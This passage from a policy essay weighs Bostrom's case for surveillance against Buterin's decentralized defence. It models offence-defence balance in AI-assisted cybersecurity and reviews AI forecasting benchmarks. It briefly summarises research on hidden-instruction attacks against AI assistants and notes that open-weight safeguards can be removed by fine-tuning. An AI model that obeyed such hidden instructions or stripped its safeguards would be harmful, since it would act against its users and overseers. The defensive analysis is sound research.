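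Bostrom illustrates policing that might be reliable enough with the "freedom tag", a wearable camera and microphone that Buterin cited as a warning. Human officers would investigate anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

Bostrom also doubts that governments can wait for the danger to become obvious. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. With a weapon that anyone could make, governments might have only hours of warning, for example if a laboratory published a result and a blogger looking for readers explained how to kill people with it. Since a surveillance system would take years to build, Bostrom suggests that a government could build one in advance and leave most of its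 powers unused.

He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could turn against its own people. He replies that a careful project begun in a calm period might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This argument depends on the project being run carefully, perhaps for decades and under later governments. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took control of it, that ideology might never face a rival.

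Bostrom doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits. His paper offers one reason for stronger institutions, and he says that reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

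Bostrom also supports differential technology development, but he thinks it fails where destruction keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances. This is his main disagreement with Buterin. If every serious threat eventually has an affordable defence, society can distribute those defences without restricting what people do, but if even one threat has none, someone has to stop the attackers.

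### The centre as a source of danger

Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and gives Covid as an example. Several governments had funded research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and he says this research may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) then took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades.

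The WHO's mistake is the best evidence for his position. When one body advises the world, its errors affect everyone who relies on it. A school that trusted the official account would have spent its money on wiping desks instead of cleaning the air.

The laboratory example is weaker because nobody has established that the pandemic began with research. If it did, Bostrom could use the same case to support closer monitoring of scientists in some laboratories. Judging the mandates requires weighing their harms against the infections they prevented, and Buterin estimates neither. Central spending also had successes, such as when the US government paid for vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

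Buterin's more general worry is that AI, including the kind the freedom tag depends on, removes the old limits on central power. His 2023 essay quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot had limited attention and had to rely on local officials, who carried out his orders imperfectly. But OpenAI was already serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar automation would let a board of five people control a country. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army of robots would remove that check.

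People's experience of government may affect how persuasive they find this. In Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that trust in authority might be the hidden cause of many disagreements about AI. Wiblin grew up in Australia with authorities he could broadly trust, while Buterin is from Russia. Buterin proposed imagining that a major government is picked at random to run the world. People who would accept their own government in that role may like the idea much less if it could be any other.

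Buterin acknowledges that decentralized groups are bad at deciding what to do about harm. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, which used quadratic funding to divide money among projects. Donors could show that they thought a project did good, but not that they thought it did harm. When he proposed letting them pay $1 to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. He observed that even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board, and that mob justice is the usual example of decentralized governance going wrong.

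He would get around the problem by making fewer of these decisions necessary. If people can get a vaccine quickly, for instance, nobody needs to go after those who spread the disease. This works only for harms that have a good enough defence.

### A pandemic at half uptake

Air filters are a good test of decentralized defence because both men want more of them. In the earlier pandemic example, air cleaning halved transmission, and masks and staying home cut the remaining transmission by 40%. Together, these measures reduced the average number of people each case infected from three to 0.9, so the outbreak shrank.

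Suppose instead that half as many buildings clean their air and half as many people wear masks or stay home. If the effects fall in proportion, air cleaning reduces transmission by 25% and the other measures reduce the remaining transmission by 20%. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.8 new cases. The table shows how an outbreak of 100 cases develops, ignoring the immunity that would eventually slow a very large outbreak.

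| Uptake, as a share of the full level | New cases from each case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 50% | 1.8 | 35,700 |
| 93.5% | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 35 |

Half uptake prevents more than 99% of the cases in the tenth round, and people can achieve it voluntarily. But the outbreak still grows unless uptake reaches about 93.5% of the full level, which is a lot to expect from volunteers. If better air-cleaning equipment removed three quarters of transmission instead of half, about 71% would be enough.

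The average also doesn't show that protection is unequal. Suppose the half with filters and masks lives in richer districts and rarely meets the other half. Each case then leads to 0.9 more in the protected districts, where the disease dies out, and to three more everywhere else, where it spreads as fast as before. A government could give the poorer districts equipment first, but it could also neglect them.

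Somebody has to buy the machines, pay for the electricity and change the filters, perhaps for years without a pandemic. Suppose cleaning the air in a café costs $500 a year and prevents $2,000 worth of illness, but only $200 of that benefit goes to the owner and staff. The rest goes to customers and the people they would have infected. Society would gain from the filter, but the owner would lose at least $300 a year by installing it and may leave it to other cafés to install theirs.

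Bostrom is pessimistic about such cases, and thinks it plausible that at least half of the world's population would be tempted to do something collectively disastrous to save less than 1% of their annual income. A building code or a subsidy would solve the café's problem, but either would again depend on a central institution.

Buterin hopes that governments won't need mandates once protection is part of ordinary infrastructure. His model is the nineteenth-century water engineering that defeated cholera, and he wants to copy the way it protected people without requiring them to change their behaviour. It is a good model for clean air, but it was hardly decentralized. A public board with the power to raise money and dig up the streets built London's great sewers.

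Once installed, filters have a large speed advantage because they are already working when an outbreak begins. A government can issue an order overnight, but only after it has recognised the danger and agreed to act. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Covid was so hard politically because it was a medium-sized medical threat. He thought that if the death rate had been 45%, everyone would have agreed to close everything down in the first two months.

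### A rule that nearly every supplier must follow

Screening orders for synthetic DNA depends on participation in a different way. Scientists can order a genetic sequence and receive it by post, so somebody could try to order the parts of a dangerous virus. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everybody, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He would also tighten the rules on checking customers.

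If 19 of 20 suppliers refuse dangerous orders, a buyer who keeps trying will eventually reach the one that doesn't, so 95% compliance only delays him. By contrast, if 95% of buildings clean their air, society gets 95% of the benefit.

Reporting refused orders makes the rule stronger. If each refusal has a 20% chance of leading the police to the buyer, and he tries the suppliers in random order, his chance of getting the DNA before they catch him is about 25%. Reporting helps only if he doesn't know which supplier is careless, because otherwise he would go there first and never be refused.

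So the rule needs a central authority that reaches across borders, since a single country that ignores it can supply criminals everywhere else. Five companies are also easier to watch than 500, but every biologist then depends on those five, including one with a good reason to order part of a virus, such as making a vaccine.

### Trusted access as a hybrid

Trusted access combines the two approaches. An AI company gives vetted organisations early or less restricted use of its model. Many organisations do the defending, but the company decides which ones.

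The argument for giving defenders early access is that they need time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in each of 1,000 programs, and each program's maintainers need 60 days to find and fix it. If everybody gets the model on the same day, all 1,000 programs may be open to attack for 60 days. If the company gives the maintainers of 200 programs a 90-day head start, those programs will have patches ready on the day of public release, but the other 800 may still be open to attack for 60 days.

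The benefit can spread far beyond the people the company chose. If those 200 programs run on most of the world's computers, a small group of maintainers can protect billions of users. But users still have to install the patches, and the head start lasts only as long as the company's lead. If a thief copies the model after 30 days, or a rival releases an equally good one, even the chosen programs are exposed for another 30 days.

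The main objection is that the company controls who gets protection. It can probably vet a large bank more easily than a hospital in a country the company's government distrusts, or a volunteer who maintains an important software library. In his 2023 essay, Buterin warned that people who control a choke point in technology use it to gather information, manipulate outcomes or shut others out. A maintainer the company rejects may never learn whether the reason was security, commercial rivalry or nationality.

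Accountability is weak for the same reason. Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that protects them badly, but not a company's access team. Buterin's example of an unaccountable body is the OpenAI board that tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Five people made the decision on secret information and refused to give details until employees threatened to leave. That dispute was about who ran the company, but a dispute over access could be just as opaque. Published criteria, a right of appeal and outsiders on the selection panel would help.

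Admitting more people makes the programme fairer but less secure. If each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker or passing the model to one, a programme with 50 users has about a 5% chance of including at least one such person. With 1,000 users, the chance is about 63%. The company can limit the damage from a bad admission by monitoring how people use the model and closing accounts, but it then monitors honest defenders too.

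### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the company that developed it no longer chooses which defenders can use it. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records anywhere, and no company can later withdraw it. Defenders in countries that a vetting team might exclude get the same model as everyone else.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that open weights widen access and help research. They report nearly 150,000 open projects on GitHub that used generative AI in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. But they have little direct evidence on the economic benefits of advanced open models, and infer them mostly from studies of open science and ordinary open-source software.

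They urge caution because publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, at small cost. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

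For defence, much depends on when a developer publishes a model's weights. If it publishes its best model immediately, attackers and defenders get it at the same time. If it gives selected defenders access a year before publication, they have that year to repair their software, but other defenders have to wait for the tool. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models lagged 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The shorter this lag, the less time the selected defenders have before attackers can use a comparable open model.

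Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which developers fully open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. This would be better than treating all models alike, but it has the same weakness as DNA screening. There is no common standard, and they point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Other developers' caution does not remove the risk if a careless one releases an equally capable model.

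Another argument for open and widely distributed AI is that many strong models might keep each other in check. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he saw the appeal but feared the balance would be unstable. A model that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead if all models improve at the same percentage rate, but its lead grows if more capable models improve faster, until the others are far behind. He also saw a case for a single central developer, since there would be less racing and someone could still shut the AI down.

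When Buterin raised the idea of a ban on extremely advanced AI research in 2023, he also suggested requiring developers to make models below the limit open. This requirement would give developers less to gain from racing and make access more equal. The combined policy would need a central authority to enforce the limit, although it is meant to spread the technology.

### Several authorities at once

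A mixed system can divide power among several bodies with overlapping responsibilities. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to work only with the permission of several independent parties, and Buterin wants three signatures to keep AI hardware running. The number of parties that must agree determines what such a system protects against.

Suppose three bodies decide on requests to search somebody's private data. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one, and their mistakes are independent.

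| Approvals needed | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three makes sense where abuse is the greater danger, as with a freedom tag. For a disease warning, one body should be able to act alone, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed pandemic. A city health department that believed Covid was airborne could then have told schools to open their windows without waiting for the WHO.

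Overlap between bodies helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Thirty national health agencies that all copy the WHO's advice offer little more protection than one. Overlap also makes it easier to avoid responsibility. If the city, the school board and the health ministry can each pay for air filters, each may wait for the others, and parents may not know whom to blame if the filters never arrive.

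Keeping power divided also takes work. Ethereum relies on many computers running compatible programs, and its community worried when one program, Prysm, had a share of more than 70%. That share later fell below 45%. Buterin says people had to coordinate to bring it down, and that the market did not do this by itself.

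## Models of when AI favours the defender

Attackers and defenders often end up with similar AI models, because early access ends and anyone can download open weights. In mathematical models of such contests, equal improvements on both sides often still shift the offence-defence balance. The same improvement can help the attacker at one level of capability and the defender at another, and slow repairs can turn the defender's gain into a loss.

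### Attackers gain first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In one of their examples, a wall along half of a country's border gives little protection because an attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending completes the wall and far more than doubles the protection. They think France might have fared notably better in 1940 if it and Germany had both had twice the resources, because cost was a significant reason France did not extend its fortifications along the Belgian border.

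Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a model of zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both search more, the defender eventually finds almost all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In their model, better AI tools have the same effect as more investment, because both raise the number of flaws that each side finds.

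The pattern depends on the defender being able, with enough investment, to protect every point of attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship with 10 interceptors, two get through on average. With 100 on each side, 20 get through on average, and the number keeps growing as both sides add more.

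### A program with 100 flaws

A simplified version of the zero-day model, with invented numbers, shows how much the outcome depends on patching. A program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. Of the flaws it finds, the defender patches a share f in time. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds it (probability p) and the defender has not patched it (probability 1 − fp), so the attacker has 100p(1 − fp) usable flaws on average.

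| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if the defender patches all its finds in time (f = 1) | If it patches 80% (f = 0.8) | If it patches half (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

With f = 1, the number of flaws left to the attacker rises and then falls as p increases, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. At p = 0.1, the defender removes only one of the ten flaws the attacker finds. This fits Eric Rescorla's argument, which they cite, that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find. At p = 0.9, the defender removes 81 of the 90 flaws the attacker finds.

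The attacker's total peaks at p = 1/(2f), which is 0.5 when the defender patches everything (f = 1). When the defender patches only half (f = 0.5), the total keeps rising until both sides find every flaw (p = 1). At p = 1, the defender would have to patch about 91% of the flaws in time to be as safe as it was at p = 0.1.

Patching speed can decide who gains from better discovery. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p, and the defender patches a fraction f of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. If p and f both start at 0.5, an AI tool that raises p to 0.9 for both sides gives the attacker 12 more usable flaws on average. Faster patching that raises f to 0.9 while p stays at 0.5 leaves the attacker with 10 fewer. The long delays before American hospitals install critical updates suggest that f can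 be low where patching matters most.

### What the example leaves out

Defenders usually know their own systems better than attackers do. They may have the source code, for instance, and a list of the machines that run it. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker finds half of them, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. If the two search independently, the attacker is left with about 25 usable flaws when the defender also finds half, but only about five when the defender finds 90.

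Early access to a better AI model could give the defender the same advantage, but it may not last. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given score on standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Attackers can run small models on ordinary computers, where no company's access rules apply. Puri cautions that a model with a good test score is not always useful.

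Defenders also have unequal access to the new tools. If attackers go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90%, and an organisation that cannot use the tools still finds 10%, the number of flaws attackers can use rises from 9 to 81 in every 100. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations in roughly this position.

Counting flaws can also understate the danger, because an attacker may need only one. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender patches every flaw it finds, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average, and a 63% chance of having at least one. The average is down from 25 at p = 0.5, but a break-in is still more likely than not to be possible.

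Whether AI "favours the defender" depends partly on how one measures the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance, including the extent of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It calls asking which side the balance favours "probably not so useful" and recommends asking instead whether and how AI will shift the balance.

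Finally, the two sides may find the same flaws if they use the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that such overlap favours the defender. If both sides find exactly the same flaws and the defender patches them all, the attacker has none left to use. But overlap helps little if the defender patches only half the flaws it finds. At p = 0.9, the attacker then still has 45 usable flaws, compared with 49.5 when the searches are independent.

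### New flaws and long queues

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds new flaws while the two sides search. They expected tools for finding flaws to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a similar distinction for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. It proves that a defender eventually blocks every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, each round of testing has at least a fixed minimum chance of finding each remaining one, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 100 possible attacks and at least a 10% chance of finding each one per round, the paper's formula gives a 99% chance of blocking them all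 within 93 rounds.

The guarantee is weaker if the system keeps growing, for example because the assistant can read longer documents. The defender still eventually blocks each attack, but there may always be another it has not blocked yet. Majumdar and Chavan also found that faster repair after a break-in can shorten the time the damage lasts without making the break-in less likely.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) is mainly about repair capacity. A team that fixes 15 flaws a week and receives reports of 20 has a backlog of 260 after a year. If AI doubles the reports to 40 a week, the backlog reaches 1,300. Faghani simulated 260 connected computer systems in which an intruder could spread between them and a flood of new reports also made staff worse at picking out the urgent cases. In the simulation, faster discovery led to more compromised systems.

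This result depends heavily on the assumption in Faghani's simulation that only known, unrepaired flaws make a system easier to break into. That is reasonable for flaws that become public, but less so for flaws that a company finds privately, since attackers might have found them even if the company had not. In the 100-flaw example, by contrast, a defender that finds a flaw and fails to patch it is no worse off than before.

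Faghani also compared remedies in a network where a few hubs connect many of the systems. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66. Segmentation, which made it harder for an intruder to move between systems, lowered it only to 0.83, and the two together lowered it to 0.62. Faghani claims in the abstract that segmentation can reduce risk more than faster repair in such networks, but in these results faster repair reduced it more.

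Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, added that attackers attract other attackers, so a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open. In their main model, the average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's rate of discovery and its spare patching capacity. They worked through an example in which AI doubles the basic rates on both sides but doesn't change how fast new flaws appear or how fast attackers finish and leave.

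| Rate | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the attacking crowd | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by the defender | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No upper limit |

Patching is now easily fast enough, but the number of attackers grows faster than flaws are found. A few flaws stay hidden for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average number of attackers per flaw becomes infinite.

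The infinite average comes partly from the model's assumptions. Real flaws cannot attract an unlimited number of attackers, and the average stays finite in an alternative version where attackers lose interest. The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the defender's rates. If AI multiplied them by 2.4 instead of 2, the same formula would give about 11 exploits per flaw, fewer than before either side had AI. The more useful result is that a defender with a fixed budget does best when its discovery rate equals its spare patching capacity. Spending more on the faster of the two does little good until the slower one catches up.

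### How much a head start helps

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, dispute that defenders gain much when both sides get the same improved AI model. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to finish installing. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch to create one.

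They compared five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides used the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 with the weakest model to 0.34 with the strongest. The defender's welfare, a score that subtracts damage and costs, barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the model just before it in the comparison, welfare improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26.

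Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer route, but their inputs suggest a second cause, which is that the same AI model improves the attacker's work more than the defender's. At the rates they assign to GPT-4o, an attacker working on one flaw needs about 39 weeks on average to prepare an exploit, and a defender needs about 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. The attacker overtakes the defender because the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rises from 4% to 26%, while the weekly chance of writing a patch rises only from 9% to 31%.

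Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated these rates from test results and other documents. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates, giving defenders some head start remained the best policy in 80 to 95% of the runs. The recommended length, 24 weeks in their main case, is less reliable because it depends on the penalty they assigned to delay. They chose that penalty from a range where the best policy is a head start of intermediate length.

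### Software, bodies and beliefs

Software is easier to defend than many other things because a company can copy one patch to millions of machines. In biology, protection has to reach people's bodies. As an invented example, a vaccine might take 20 days to design and 280 days to test, manufacture and deliver. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 300 days to 282. The same speed-up would cut the total from 220 days to 40 for an attacker who needs 200 days to design a pathogen and 20 to make it. An equal improvement in design can therefore favour the side with less to do afterwards.

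Defenders with a better model may fail even at designing a countermeasure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, a head start would be worth less to defenders in biology than in software. Air filters don't depend on finding a cure, but they give only partial protection.

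With persuasion, a correction helps only if it reaches someone who saw the false claim and that person believes the correction. If corrections reach 60% of the people who saw the claim and convince half of those they reach, they protect 30%. By analogy with the 100-flaw example, f is 0.3, so better tools on both sides would keep helping whoever spreads the claim.

Having the best model may not give defenders much of an advantage in political persuasion either. Puri cites research in which open models with only 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

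*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that publishing a program's code often favours defence, but tentatively concludes that publishing AI models probably shifts the balance towards attack as the models become more capable. One reason to expect this difference is that maintainers can fix a reported flaw in a published program, whereas no equivalent fix exists for people deceived with the help of a published AI model.

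### How people respond to better protection

Risk compensation, which the 2021 agenda raised as a concern about forecasting tools, can also undermine all these calculations. Suppose a company connects 10 systems to the Internet, each with a 10% chance of a break-in during the year, so it expects one break-in. AI tools halve the chance to 5%, and the company feels safe enough to connect 25 systems. It now expects 1.25 break-ins, more than it did without the tools. The company presumably gets some use from the 15 extra systems, but some of the damage may fall on customers who had no say in the decision.

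*Beyond Defensive Technology* applies the idea to war. A country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war, and its enemies may attack it first. The essay suggests "anti risk-compensation engineering", such as bunkers that destroy themselves if their owner starts an illegitimate war. It concedes that organisations are very unlikely to accept technology that might fail them this way. Somebody would also have to decide which wars are illegitimate. A company could do something much simpler and stop connecting new systems until it has cleared its backlog of patches.

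Defenders also respond to better attacks. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that it would have been a mistake to predict a large rise in assassinations, because bodyguards could adapt. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from attackers' tools alone, although it doesn't show that the balance stayed the same. A president may be as safe as before only because he has many more guards and no longer walks in the street. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* similarly argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance.

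For states, the cost of adapting to an offence-defence balance can change which balance is best. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires many weapons and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A partial shift towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off, which complicates Buterin's hope that defensive technology will protect other countries as mountains protected Switzerland.

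## Experiments on machine forecasting

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues did not know whether machine learning could forecast world events well enough to help political leaders. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on precise questions whose answers would be known in a few months. But those questions are quite different from the rare crises that motivated their proposal, and even good forecasts help only if leaders act on them.

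### How a forecasting test works

A forecasting test needs questions whose answers nobody will dispute later. One such question was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023, leaving the launchpad intact and under its own power. Starship did so on 20 April. Forecasters answer with a probability, using only information from before the date of the forecast. A live test guarantees this because the event hasn't happened yet. For a test on past events, researchers pick a model whose training data ends before the questions open and let it read only news from before a chosen date.

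The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters do best under this rule by giving their honest probability. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

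Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

### From Autocast to a "superhuman" bot

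Hendrycks and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda with two others, soon helped to build such a test. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments into a dataset called Autocast. They added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that they could give a model the news in the order the human forecasters had seen it. They trained models on questions from before mid-2021 and tested them on questions that resolved over the following year.

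The models forecast poorly. On true-or-false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best result was 37%, compared with 81% for the crowd. Access to news helped a little, since a model of the same size without it scored 60% on the true-or-false questions. The comparison favours the crowd, because Zou and colleagues used its last forecast before each question closed, and crowds get more accurate as that date approaches.

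Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, came much closer. Steinhardt was again a co-author. Their system worked in several steps:

1. A language model broke the question into parts and wrote search queries for each.
2. The system fetched news articles from before the simulated date of the forecast.
3. A model discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest.
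4. Models reasoned about the summaries and produced several probabilities.
5. The system averaged these after dropping extreme values.

The system scored 0.179 on 914 questions, while the crowds on the forecasting platforms scored 0.149. GPT-4 without any news had scored 0.208, and most other models had done about as well as guessing.

Halawi and colleagues also reported settings in which the system matched or beat the crowd. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, for example, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. Both were only slightly better than always forecasting 50%, which would have scored 0.25. More usefully, the average of the two forecasts scored 0.146 over all the questions, slightly better than the crowd alone.

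In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety made a much stronger claim, that its forecasting bot was superhuman. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, announced the bot, FiveThirtyNine, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They reported that it was 87.7% accurate on 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. They called it superhuman because it performed about as well as a crowd, and a crowd usually outperforms the individuals in it.

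Halawi ran the bot's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. He also disputed the assumption that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before any of the events in the test. The model could name Mike Johnson as the new Speaker of the US House of Representatives, but he was elected at the end of that month, and a question in the dataset was about his election.

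*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven Metaculus analyses and the wider literature, also reports that the bot's Brier score on the original 177 questions was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The bot beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment that corrects probabilities that are systematically too cautious or too bold. Nobody had applied the same adjustment to the crowd's forecasts. The claim that the bot matched crowds was premature in 2024, and even the original numbers did not justify calling it "superhuman".

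### How answers leak into tests on past events

Critics also suspected that the bot had read some of the answers. One test question asked whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for the topic with a cut-off in October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 but updated on 19 April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code did check for tags showing when an article had last changed, but he doubted that the tags were reliable.

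In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo and found that neither reliably kept later information out of forecasting tests on past events.

A search limited to articles from before a certain date can still reveal the answer to a forecasting question, even if the articles have not been edited since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search that is supposed to stop before 6 January 2021 but returns an article on how the US Electoral College works because of what happened at the Capitol that day. Few people had much reason to read about the subject before that month. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If researchers write their questions from later news reports, few questions will be about companies that shut down, so a question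 about a company's 2025 results is a hint that the company survived.

Halawi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by spacing their simulated forecast dates according to each question's planned closing date rather than the date it resolved. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve in March only if the thing has happened, so dates based on when questions resolved would have carried information about the answer.

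A few leaked answers can spoil a comparison. Suppose a system would score 0.18 without leaks. If the answers to one question in six leak and the system gets all of those questions perfectly right, its score becomes 0.15. That difference is about as large as the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

Leakage is a particular problem for the 2021 proposal to test machines on pivotal events in history. The training data of a model trained on the modern Internet includes hundreds of accounts of how the Cuban Missile Crisis ended. Telling the model to ignore them doesn't work well, according to research cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*. A fair test would need a model trained on nothing written after October 1962.

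### Machines against the best humans in 2026

Live tests avoid most of these problems. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet. It compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises early results, in which superforecasters scored 0.096, the public about 0.121, and the best models about 0.122 even when they could see the crowd's forecasts on some questions.

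By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system came from the start-up Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. A program generates half of the benchmark's questions from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These test judgement better because many concern one-off events, and Cassi's system now ranked just above the superforecasters on them too.

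But the superforecasters had not answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to relying on a baseline from 2024. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters.

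On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. A program that simply copied the price would therefore be hard to tell apart from either, so parity on these questions is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

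Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots cannot see the human forecasts. The humans are its Pro forecasters, chosen from the best on the site. In the table, a score of zero means the team of leading bots was as accurate as the team of Pros, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
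|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
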